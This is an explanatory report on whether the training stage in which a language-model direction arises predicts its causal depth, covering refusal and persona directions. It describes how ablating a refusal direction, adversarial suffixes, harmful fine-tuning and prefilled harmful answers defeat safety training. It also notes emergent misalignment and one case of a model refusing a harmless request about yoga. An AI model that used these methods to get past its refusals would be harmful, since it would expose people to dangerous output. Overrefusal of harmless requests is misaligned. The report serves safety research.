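# Whether the training stage where a representation arises predicts its causal depth

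## What a direction in a language model is, and what the training stages do

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers train it in stages, first on an enormous body of text and then on much smaller sets of examples that turn it into an assistant. Researchers have found directions inside the trained network, which are patterns in its internal numbers that track some property of the text or of the coming answer, such as whether the model is about to refuse. The question in this report is whether the stage at which the model learned a direction predicts how much of the model's behaviour depends on that direction.

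### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights (the network's learned numbers) to make the token that actually followed more probable. Over trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, the model learns grammar, facts and the ways many kinds of people write, including rude and malicious ones. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it is given.

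The Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a good example of the relative sizes of the stages. The table follows the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the version for ordinary chat. The figures come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), and each share is a stage's token count divided by the total for all stages that have one.

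| Stage | Amount of training | Share of counted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 96.8% |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 1.6% |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 0.8% |
| SFT on answers with written-out reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens | 0.7% |
| SFT on direct answers | 3.4 billion tokens | 0.06% |
| DPO | 260,000 pairs of answers | no token count |
| Reinforcement learning | 450 steps | no token count |

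Even if every answer in the last two stages ran to its maximum length, each would stay below ten billion tokens.

Midtraining uses the same objective as pretraining, but on a smaller, selected mix of text with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering. A short extension on long documents follows. Ettinger and colleagues count both stages as part of building the base model, and they put instruction data and reasoning traces into the midtraining mix to prepare for later training. A researcher who finds an assistant-like direction in the finished base model therefore cannot conclude that it came from ordinary web text, since it may have come from the instruction data. The proportions also vary a good deal between models. For SmolLM3, another open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion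 of midtraining and long-context training together, and 37.5 billion of post-training. The middle stages thus make up about 28% of SmolLM3's training tokens, compared with about 2.5% of Olmo 3's.

Post-training is the set of stages that turn the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example conversations whose answers the developers want it to imitate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It measures this change against a frozen copy of the model from before the stage, which discourages the model from drifting far. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt (eight in Olmo 3). A program checks the answers where the task allows it, for example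 by running code against tests, and another language model grades the rest. Training then makes the answers that score above the average for their prompt more probable.

Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, uses less than 1% of the training tokens, but token counts are a poor guide to influence. The learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update, is about three hundred times lower in DPO and reinforcement learning than at its peak in pretraining, so these stages change the weights gently. However, the post-training data are concentrated. About 5% of the prompts for SFT on direct answers and about 10% of the DPO prompts are categorised as safety, while the reinforcement learning set has no safety category. If this model learned to refuse in post-training, it probably did so from a small amount of text aimed specifically at that behaviour.

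### The residual stream and how to find a direction in it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps, for each token, a long list of numbers, the token's activation vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the vector they received:

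x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. Because layers add to the stream, what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. For the same reason, a change that an experimenter makes at a middle layer carries through to the output.

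Many researchers hypothesise that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that the amount of a concept in an activation is the length of the activation's component along a certain vector. The simplest way to look for that vector is the difference in means. One runs the model on a set A of texts that have the property and a set B that lack it, and computes

d = mean(activations on A) − mean(activations on B).

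Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers instead of several thousand. Two harmful requests give (2, 6) and (8, 4), with mean (5, 5). Two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The direction d is the difference between the means, (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing d by its length gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). The component of any activation h along d is the dot product h·u, which is 7 for the harmful mean and 2 for the harmless one.

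Steering adds a multiple of the direction, h + c·d. With c = 1, the harmless activation (1, 2) becomes (4, 6), and its component along d rises from 2.2 to 7.2, about where harmful requests usually lie. If the model now refuses this harmless request, the direction can cause refusal. Ablation subtracts the whole component, h − (h·u)u. The harmful activation (2, 6) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, so ablation turns it into (2, 6) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), whose component along d is zero. Ablation deletes the information along d for every input, rather than making a harmful request look like a typical harmless one, since harmless requests in this example average 2. If refusals stop, refusal depended on that information.

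The difference in means includes everything that separates the two sets on average. If the harmful requests had also been longer, d would partly track length. Finding a vector that separates A from B therefore shows only that the difference is readable from the model's activations. Showing that the model uses the vector requires steering or ablation.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

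cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposites, whatever their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two directions drawn at random typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.3 is far from chance, though somewhat less far in real models, whose activations are concentrated in some directions more than others. Steering along one vector also moves the activations along any other vector that isn't perpendicular to it. If the cosine between *a* and *b* is 0.3, a push of length 10 along *a* shifts the component along *b* by 3.

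### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether one direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the answer. The difference between the two averages gave one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token. They then kept the vector that, on separate validation prompts, worked best at stopping refusals when ablated and causing them when added, while otherwise changing the model little. They therefore chose the refusal direction for its effect on behaviour as well as for separating the two sets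 of instructions.

The unmodified models refused 100 new harmful requests almost every time. Ablating the direction at all layers and token positions steeply reduced refusal rates, and the models wrote answers that a separate classifier marked as unsafe. Adding the vector at one layer raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

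The ablation changed little else. After Arditi and colleagues built it into the weights, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on a broad exam-style test, against 79.9 before, and most other models also stayed within the margin of error on tests of general ability. Only accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, topics close to those chat models refuse, so this drop may also be an effect of the change in refusal.

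A smaller observation, in one model and without any intervention on the activations, supports the same conclusion. In Qwen 1.8B, the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. The one adversarial suffix tested (a string optimised to defeat refusal) lowered the similarity for harmful instructions to about the harmless level, but a random suffix of the same length did not.

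The claim that a single direction mediates refusal is less certain than the paper's title suggests. After its refusal direction was removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of a further 159 harmful requests when its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) was present, and to 79.9% when it was absent. Qwen 7B's rates were close, at 79.2% with its system prompt and 74.8% without. Removing the direction seems to leave intact something in Llama 2 that can still keep the model from complying.

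The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does. Arditi and colleagues concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. Their method is unlikely to settle this, because harmful instructions differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in making a chat model refuse, and the difference in means combines the two. The main result also doesn't show when in training the direction arose, because all 13 models had already gone through chat training. The comparison with base models is relevant to that question.

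### Persona vectors and the good-versus-bad axis

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil (actively seeking to harm or manipulate people) or sycophantic (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right). In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". The paper uses the word for a behavioural disposition that one can describe in words and score with a rubric.

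A persona vector is also a difference in means. The experimenter writes prompts to elicit the trait and prompts to elicit its opposite, and the model answers both sets. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the experimenter discards answers that miss the cutoff on either score. The persona vector at a given layer is the mean activation over the tokens of the remaining trait-showing answers, minus the mean over the tokens of the opposite ones. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues follow, 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction yield 100 answers per persona.

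Persona vectors are computed from activations on the tokens of the model's own answer, whereas Arditi and colleagues took their activations before the answer begins. A persona vector and a refusal direction therefore differ both in concept and in where the activations were measured, and a low cosine similarity between them could come from either difference.

Persona vectors have practical uses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training methods, mentions monitoring a model for a trait and steering with a negative multiple to suppress one that fine-tuning has brought in. Comparing the effect across training stages takes an extra step, because the typical length of activations changes a lot during pretraining, and a push that is large for an early checkpoint may be trivial for a late one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore steer with

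h + c·μ·v/|v|,

where v is the persona vector and μ the average length of the activations at that layer in the model they are steering. The coefficient c is then a fraction of the normal activation length, and c = 0.1 means a push of the same relative size in every checkpoint.

The good-versus-bad persona axis is a bolder proposal and is still a hypothesis. It holds that a single direction separates well-meaning characters from malicious ones and shapes many behaviours at once. Such an axis would explain emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Persona vectors do not establish that the axis exists, because the method always produces one vector per trait. It would produce a vector for evil even if the model's representation of evil had nothing in common with those of rudeness or sycophancy. For the hypothesis to hold, the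 vectors for different bad traits would need to share a substantial component, which cosine similarity could help to detect, and steering along that component alone would have to change all the behaviours that supposedly depend on it.

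## The argument that pretrained directions are deep and later ones superficial

A common argument about safety training has three premises:

1. Directions that separate good characters from bad ones arise in pretraining (the persona premise).
2. Refusal arises in post-training (the refusal premise).
3. What a model learns in pretraining is deep, and what it learns later is superficial (the depth premise).

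The conclusion is that refusal merely sits on top of the good-versus-bad persona axis.

The first two premises are empirical and have some support. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors after 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, and those early vectors still steered the finished chat model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that a base model's refusal direction differs from the post-trained model's and has little effect when applied to the post-trained model. They also found that the direction for whether a statement is true stays much the same.

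Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that pretraining gives a model two directions, one whose component *h* tracks how harmful a request is and one whose component *p* tracks how malicious the character speaking is. Post-training then adds a refusal signal *r*, and the model refuses whenever *r* is above zero. Two possible versions of that signal are

r = max(0, h − 2)

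r = max(0, h − p − 2).

For a request with *h* = 5 and a benign character (*p* = 0), both formulas give *r* = 3 and the model refuses. If the character turns malicious and *p* rises to 4, the first formula still gives 3, while the second gives 0 and the model complies. Refusal depends on persona only in the second formula, yet both formulas satisfy all three premises, since *p* is old, *r* is new and the model computes *r* from older material.

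The argument therefore needs an unstated fourth premise, that refusal depends on the persona axis in particular. Refusal arises later than nearly all of the many directions that pretraining produces, including those for grammar, topic and language, so its later origin does not show that it depends on the persona axis. Supporting this premise would require changing the persona component and checking whether refusal changes with it.

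"Sits on top of" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model uses the persona axis to determine whether to refuse, as in the second formula, or that refusal hides a malicious character that would appear if refusal were removed. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction, their models answered harmful requests, but a character that was merely obliging, not malicious, would also do that.

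### Where the depth premise comes from

The premise that pretrained directions are deep and later ones superficial comes mainly from the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it which already learned formats to use when answering users. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading chat models of early 2023. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of the prompts, Bard's on 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, on 65%.

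Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed a full or partial refusal. The model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, although to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. Thirteen examples would hardly have been enough if pretraining had not already supplied most of what a sensible refusal requires. But even if the model had little left to learn, much of its final behaviour could still depend on what those examples taught. The hypothesis also concerns knowledge and capabilities, whereas refusal is a disposition, and a model may decline to explain something it is able to explain.

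In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by comparing the token choices of a base model and its chat version. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and recorded how it ranked the chat model's token. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Most of the tokens ranked lower were stylistic, such as "Hello" or "Remember", and the models differed less later in the answers. In their evaluation, a base model given a suitable system prompt and three example answers matched or beat fine-tuned chat models.

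Averages over tokens are a poor guide to refusal, though. Lin and colleagues list "cannot" and "sorry" among the tokens that post-training often shifts. Post-training might change only the first word of a 100-token answer, from "Sure" to "Sorry", because the base model, given "Sorry", would quite likely continue with the rest of the refusal. The comparison would then count 99% of the positions as unchanged, although the model has gone from complying to refusing.

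The idea that fine-tuning adds only a thin layer over what a model learned in pretraining comes most directly from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what pretraining had taught. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model on tasks that included counting the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

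Models that had seen very little *b*-counting in pretraining seem to have learned it through a small transformation of their older ability to count *a*, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the ability to count *a*, and accuracy on the new task fell. Retraining also restored the old ability quickly, in 100 to 1,000 steps where pretraining had included plenty of *b*-counting and about 3,000 where it had not, whereas a comparison model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining needed 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*.

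A test on models that write children's stories gave a similar result. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of a model's stories with plot twists to 12%, the same as in a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the control model. The control model had caught up by 3,000 steps.

The older ability survived fine-tuning in these experiments, which is good evidence for the depth premise if depth means survival. The same experiments count against the premise if depth means control over behaviour, because a handful of late-trained neurons determined which task the model performed for as long as they were in place. The result also depends on a low learning rate. Fine-tuning sometimes changed the older computation at a tenth of the average pretraining learning rate, but there was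 little sign of this at a hundredth.

In the most recent source, *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chat model behaves. They cite considerable evidence that post-trained models reuse representations from pretraining. Researchers can usually fit a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, to a base model and then use it on the resulting chat model. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

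The persona selection model nearly supplies the missing dependence premise. If refusing is one of the Assistant's traits, then changing the character should change refusal. But some of the evidence Marks and colleagues give on refusal counts against this. Some features exist only in post-trained models (under 1% in one study), and these often concern refusal. Marks and colleagues add that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate reuse. They also say it is very poorly understood how far post-training only draws out what was already there. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

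Post-training also affects what the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on making a biological weapon, without chat formatting, it always changed the subject. In another test, the model had to continue a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a very harmful one. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, which would be compatible with the persona account, or that the model as a whole has acquired similar preferences.

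### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to define "superficial" and measure it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that the early studies show only that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. The paper defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from retraining only its output projection, the last step, which turns activations into token scores. Retraining that step alone was not enough for good performance on tasks such as grade-school mathematics.

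*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* rejects that definition, on the grounds that knowledge can be present in a model without being readable by a linear map. It measures instead how much information one has to add to a model to get a given performance. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is

C(T at δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ.

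The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of weight changes. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the measured lengths are upper bounds, but even these are low. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%.

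The same measurements show that post-training has a large effect. The base version of SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, and the base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million. For the post-trained versions, length made little difference beyond about 10,000 bits. This may be partly because the developers had included training data for the same tests in post-training. None of the tasks involves refusal, but a change in refusal could be superficial by this definition and still reverse a model's behaviour, because "do the opposite of what the base model would do" is a very short program.

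Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what models represent with what they answer. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In six base models and their post-trained versions, linear classifiers trained on the activations separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. On average, post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on the d′ scale, which measures how far apart two groups lie in units of their spread.

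In two models with a checkpoint for each training stage, the change came during SFT. To locate it within the network, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and the results suggested that it was in the early layers. On a second task, judging whether negated statements are true, post-training corrected the answers of several base models. These models had answered poorly even though a classifier could read the truth from their activations almost perfectly.

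These results partly fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the models' representation of the text largely survived. They don't fit the idea of a thin top layer, because the weights behind the change on the authorship task were near the bottom of the network. The strongest evidence against the depth premise is that the base models had learned in pretraining a clear representation of who wrote a text, yet it had little proper influence on their answers. Learning a representation early is evidently not enough to make it control what a model does.

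### The reasons for the depth premise

Pretraining involves far more data and updates than later training, which is a good reason to expect most of a model's knowledge to come from it. This is a much weaker reason to expect any single behaviour to come from pretraining, because post-training data are so concentrated. Zhou and colleagues got mostly safe responses with 13 examples. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements on news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. This improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but inverted them on chat messages.

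The token counts for Olmo 3 also favour early directions less clearly than one might expect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could first extract persona vectors after roughly 13 billion tokens of pretraining, whereas the two SFT stages of the 7B Instruct model together use 48.8 billion. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that pretraining went on refining the persona vectors for trillions of tokens afterwards. But this makes depth depend on how long training keeps reinforcing a direction, and a direction could appear early without much later reinforcement. The imbalance between the stages may also shrink. Marks and colleagues expect that as developers scale up post-training, the view that it only elicits existing abilities will weaken.

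Post-training also tends to build new features out of old ones. Marks and colleagues think that deep learning has a bias towards such reuse, and compare it to evolution, which adapted the forelimb of a common ancestor into many different limbs. If they are right, damage to an old feature can disable newer ones that use it. In the toy network with r = max(0, h − 2), for example, removing *h* ends all refusals. Removing *r* also ends them but leaves the model's recognition of harm intact, so the newer direction is the more specific control over refusing. Refusal almost certainly draws on something from pretraining, but that could be the recognition of harm, the persona axis, both or something else.

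Another reason is that some post-training methods penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, set out the mathematics for reinforcement learning with such a penalty. For a prompt x, training looks for a new distribution q over answers y that maximises

average of R(x, y) under q − β · KL(q ‖ p₀),

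where R is the reward, p₀ is the starting model's distribution, KL is a standard measure of how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best q multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The odds of refusing rather than complying are then

log [q(refuse) / q(comply)] = log [p₀(refuse) / p₀(comply)] + [R(refuse) − R(comply)] / β.

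Suppose the starting model is 500 times as likely to comply with a harmful request as to refuse it, and refusing earns one more unit of reward than complying. The first term on the right is then −6.2. With a strong penalty, β = 0.5, the second term is 2, and compliance remains about 68 times as likely as refusal. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the second term is 10, and refusal becomes about 44 times as likely as compliance. Li and Liu point out that reward training can therefore produce seemingly sudden changes in behaviour.

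Under a strong KL penalty, training mostly reweights answers the model could already produce and is less likely to add new capabilities, but behaviour can still change a lot. The penalty compares only output probabilities, so it doesn't directly constrain the network's internal workings. The frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison is usually the model after SFT, so staying close to it is different from staying close to the base model. The ordinary SFT loss has no such penalty.

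The most persuasive reason for this view is probably that safety training is easy to undo. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* notes that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, readily defeat alignment. Arditi and colleagues nearly abolished refusal in several models by ablating one direction in each. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper, although they extrapolate from much simpler models. Refusal is fragile under these interventions, and models keep the ability to answer harmful requests.

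However, a fragile representation can still strongly influence behaviour, as the ablation result shows for the refusal direction. The argument from fragility also needs a comparison with something learned in pretraining, such as persona, which seems to be fragile too. Marks and colleagues describe how fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm humans. They would explain this as a switch to another character already available from pretraining, with the underlying representations still in place. But the representation of refusal may also remain in place under a jailbreak. The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues tested did not change the weights and only lowered the activation along the refusal direction.

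## What causal depth can mean

Refusal can be easy to remove and still control what a chat model does, so "deep" must be defined more exactly before experiments can show whether early directions are deeper than late ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed an influential definition of depth for safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and noted that depth may have other dimensions. The table gives five measures, each with a test that works for both persona and refusal directions. The forward pass is one run of the network, from the input text to the scores for the next token.

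| Measure | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | How early in the forward pass does the network compute the representation? | Find the first layer at which a classifier can read it and steering it changes behaviour |
| Breadth | What share of the model's behaviours depends on it? | Ablate it and count the changes on a fixed list of behaviours |
| Mediation | Do other representations act through it, or does it act through them? | Change one representation while holding the other at its original value |
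| Durability | How much further training removes it? | Train on a fixed dataset and track how much of its effect remains |
| Extent over the answer | How many output tokens does it shape? | Compare next-token probabilities with and without it at each position |

### Position in the network

The test for position requires steering as well as reading because a classifier at an early layer might predict harmfulness from a request's topic, before the network has computed anything about harm.

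The layer where a representation acts has no fixed relation to when in training it arose. Pretraining trains every layer, and post-training can change any of them. Laubrock's results suggested that post-training had altered authorship judgements through the early layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studies two chat models, with 28 and 32 layers, in which a persona direction that pretraining may have built seems to act late, around layers 20 to 22.

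The different uses of "deep" add to the confusion. A "deep" network has many layers, and *First Token Matters* (2026) accordingly uses "deep layers" for the last ones, nearest the output, which a supporter of the depth premise would presumably call superficial. It studies reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In their last layers, words that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", fall in rank and words such as "Okay" rise, whether or not the model eventually refuses. "Deep alignment" usually refers to how many output tokens safety training affects, not to layers.

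### Breadth

To measure breadth, one ablates the direction and calculates

B = (behaviours that change by more than a set amount) / (behaviours tested).

B depends heavily on the list of behaviours. Suppose ablating a refusal direction changes every refusal test and no general ability test. B is 0.5 if the list has ten tests of each kind, but 0.05 if it has one refusal test and nineteen ability tests. Comparing a persona direction with a refusal direction therefore requires the same list for both, preferably one drawn up without either direction in mind.

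By most measures, the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models is narrow, since ablating it left general ability almost unchanged. When Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) repeated the experiment on four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, ablation stopped refusals less reliably and typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by a relative 5–30%. Refusal may share more of its mechanisms with other abilities in these models, or the extracted direction may have included something besides refusal.

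### Mediation

Mediation concerns the route by which one representation affects behaviour. Suppose a direction that represents a well-meaning character affects how often a model refuses harmful requests. It might do this by changing the refusal signal (the component of the activations along the refusal direction) or by a route that bypasses it.

Let R(persona, signal) be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The persona direction is either intact or ablated, and s₁ and s₀ are the values that the refusal signal takes on each request in those two cases. Then

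total effect = R(intact, s₁) − R(ablated, s₀)

direct effect = R(intact, s₁) − R(ablated, s₁)

indirect effect = R(ablated, s₁) − R(ablated, s₀).

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. To measure R(ablated, s₁), the experimenter runs the model normally and records the refusal signal, then runs it again, ablating the persona direction and writing the recorded signal back in.

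In an invented example, the model refuses 0.97 of harmful requests. Ablating the persona direction lowers this to 0.40, but with the refusal signal held at its original value it falls only to 0.90. So

total effect = 0.97 − 0.40 = 0.57

direct effect = 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07

indirect effect = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

share mediated = 0.50 / 0.57 ≈ 88%.

Persona would then affect refusal mainly by changing the refusal signal.

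The 88% figure assumes that the signal and the persona direction do not interact, so that a given drop in the signal lowers refusal by the same amount whether or not the persona direction is intact. A fourth run, with persona intact and the signal set to s₀, can test this. Without interaction, refusal in that run would be 0.97 − 0.50 = 0.47. If it were 0.75 instead, lowering the signal alone would reduce refusal by 0.22, ablating persona alone would reduce it by 0.07, and the remaining 0.28 would appear only when both change. The mediated share would then range from 39% to 88%, depending on how much of that 0.28 is counted as mediated. Interaction is quite likely for refusal, because a model that refuses above some threshold may still refuse after either change alone but not after both.

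The calculation also assumes that the refusal direction captures the model's whole refusal signal. If another direction carries part of that signal, the calculation will wrongly count any influence persona has through it as direct. The opposite error occurs when the persona and refusal directions overlap. Ablating persona then changes the measured refusal signal through geometry alone, and the calculation counts that change as mediation even if the network doesn't use persona to compute refusal.

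A further assumption is that the intervention keeps the model in a realistic state. Writing an old signal into an altered run may produce activations that never occur naturally, and the model's response to them may not reflect its ordinary behaviour. In studies of people, hidden causes can also affect both the mediator and the outcome. This is less of a problem in a network, because the experimenter sets the mediator directly.

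Swapping the roles tests whether the refusal signal acts through persona. But within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a representation that first appears at layer 20 cannot act through one that the network has finished computing by layer 14. It can do so only by changing the text the model writes, which becomes input for the next token.

In reasoning models, that text can itself be the mediator. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and then five answers for each chain. The answers varied much less in how far they complied once the chain was fixed, which would not happen if the prompt alone determined the outcome. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation with the chain fixed was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this model refuses so often that its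 answers varied little to begin with.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) reach an apparently opposite conclusion in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. In four open reasoning models, they trained a linear classifier on the activation at the first token of the chain of thought to predict whether the model would finally refuse. The classifier's AUROC was 0.84–0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliance, and 0.5 is chance. Turning the chain of thought off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts.

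These results are compatible. Most prompts may be clear enough that processing the prompt nearly determines the outcome, while the chain of thought determines it for borderline ones. For some borderline prompts in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of the chain alone could determine the outcome. The classifier result also shows only that the outcome can be predicted early, not that the model uses the information the classifier relies on.

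### Durability

A simple measure of durability is the fraction of a direction's effect that remains after *n* steps of further training:

D(n) = effect after n steps / effect before.

The effect might be how much ablating the direction changes the refusal rate. Measuring behaviour alone is not enough, because fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour while leaving the underlying representation in place, as it did in the models that Jain and colleagues trained to count letters.

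Durability also depends on what the further training teaches. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 3.3%, whereas fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised it to 88.9%. Testing whether persona is more durable than refusal would therefore require the same data, learning rate and number of steps for both. Even then, one could appear more durable only because the new data did not target it.

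### Extent over the answer

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. In their tests with 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then tested these openings on base models, which have had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting its answer with "I cannot" reduced the rate to 16.4%, and starting it with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced it to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the longer opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. So the base models could already continue a refusal, and safety training could produce most of the safe behaviour just by making such an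 opening likely.

To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model along fixed harmful answers. At position k they calculated

KL( p_chat(next token | request, first k − 1 tokens) ‖ p_base(next token | same text) ).

This KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with openings, because it includes everything that post-training changed, and Lin and colleagues had found a similar decline in ordinary answers. One could measure how far a single direction's effect extends by comparing the same chat model with and without that direction.

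The rate of harmful answers confirmed the pattern. When given the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama often continued it. Qi and colleagues then trained this model further on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. In half the cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour.

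| Tokens of a harmful answer already in place | Harmful answers, original chat model | Harmful answers, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The extra training also raised the KL divergence at later positions. In the published version of the paper, Qi and colleagues (2025) caution that KL doesn't show the direction of a change and would rise just as much if the model had become less safe there. The rates in the table are therefore better evidence that safety training now affects more of the answer.

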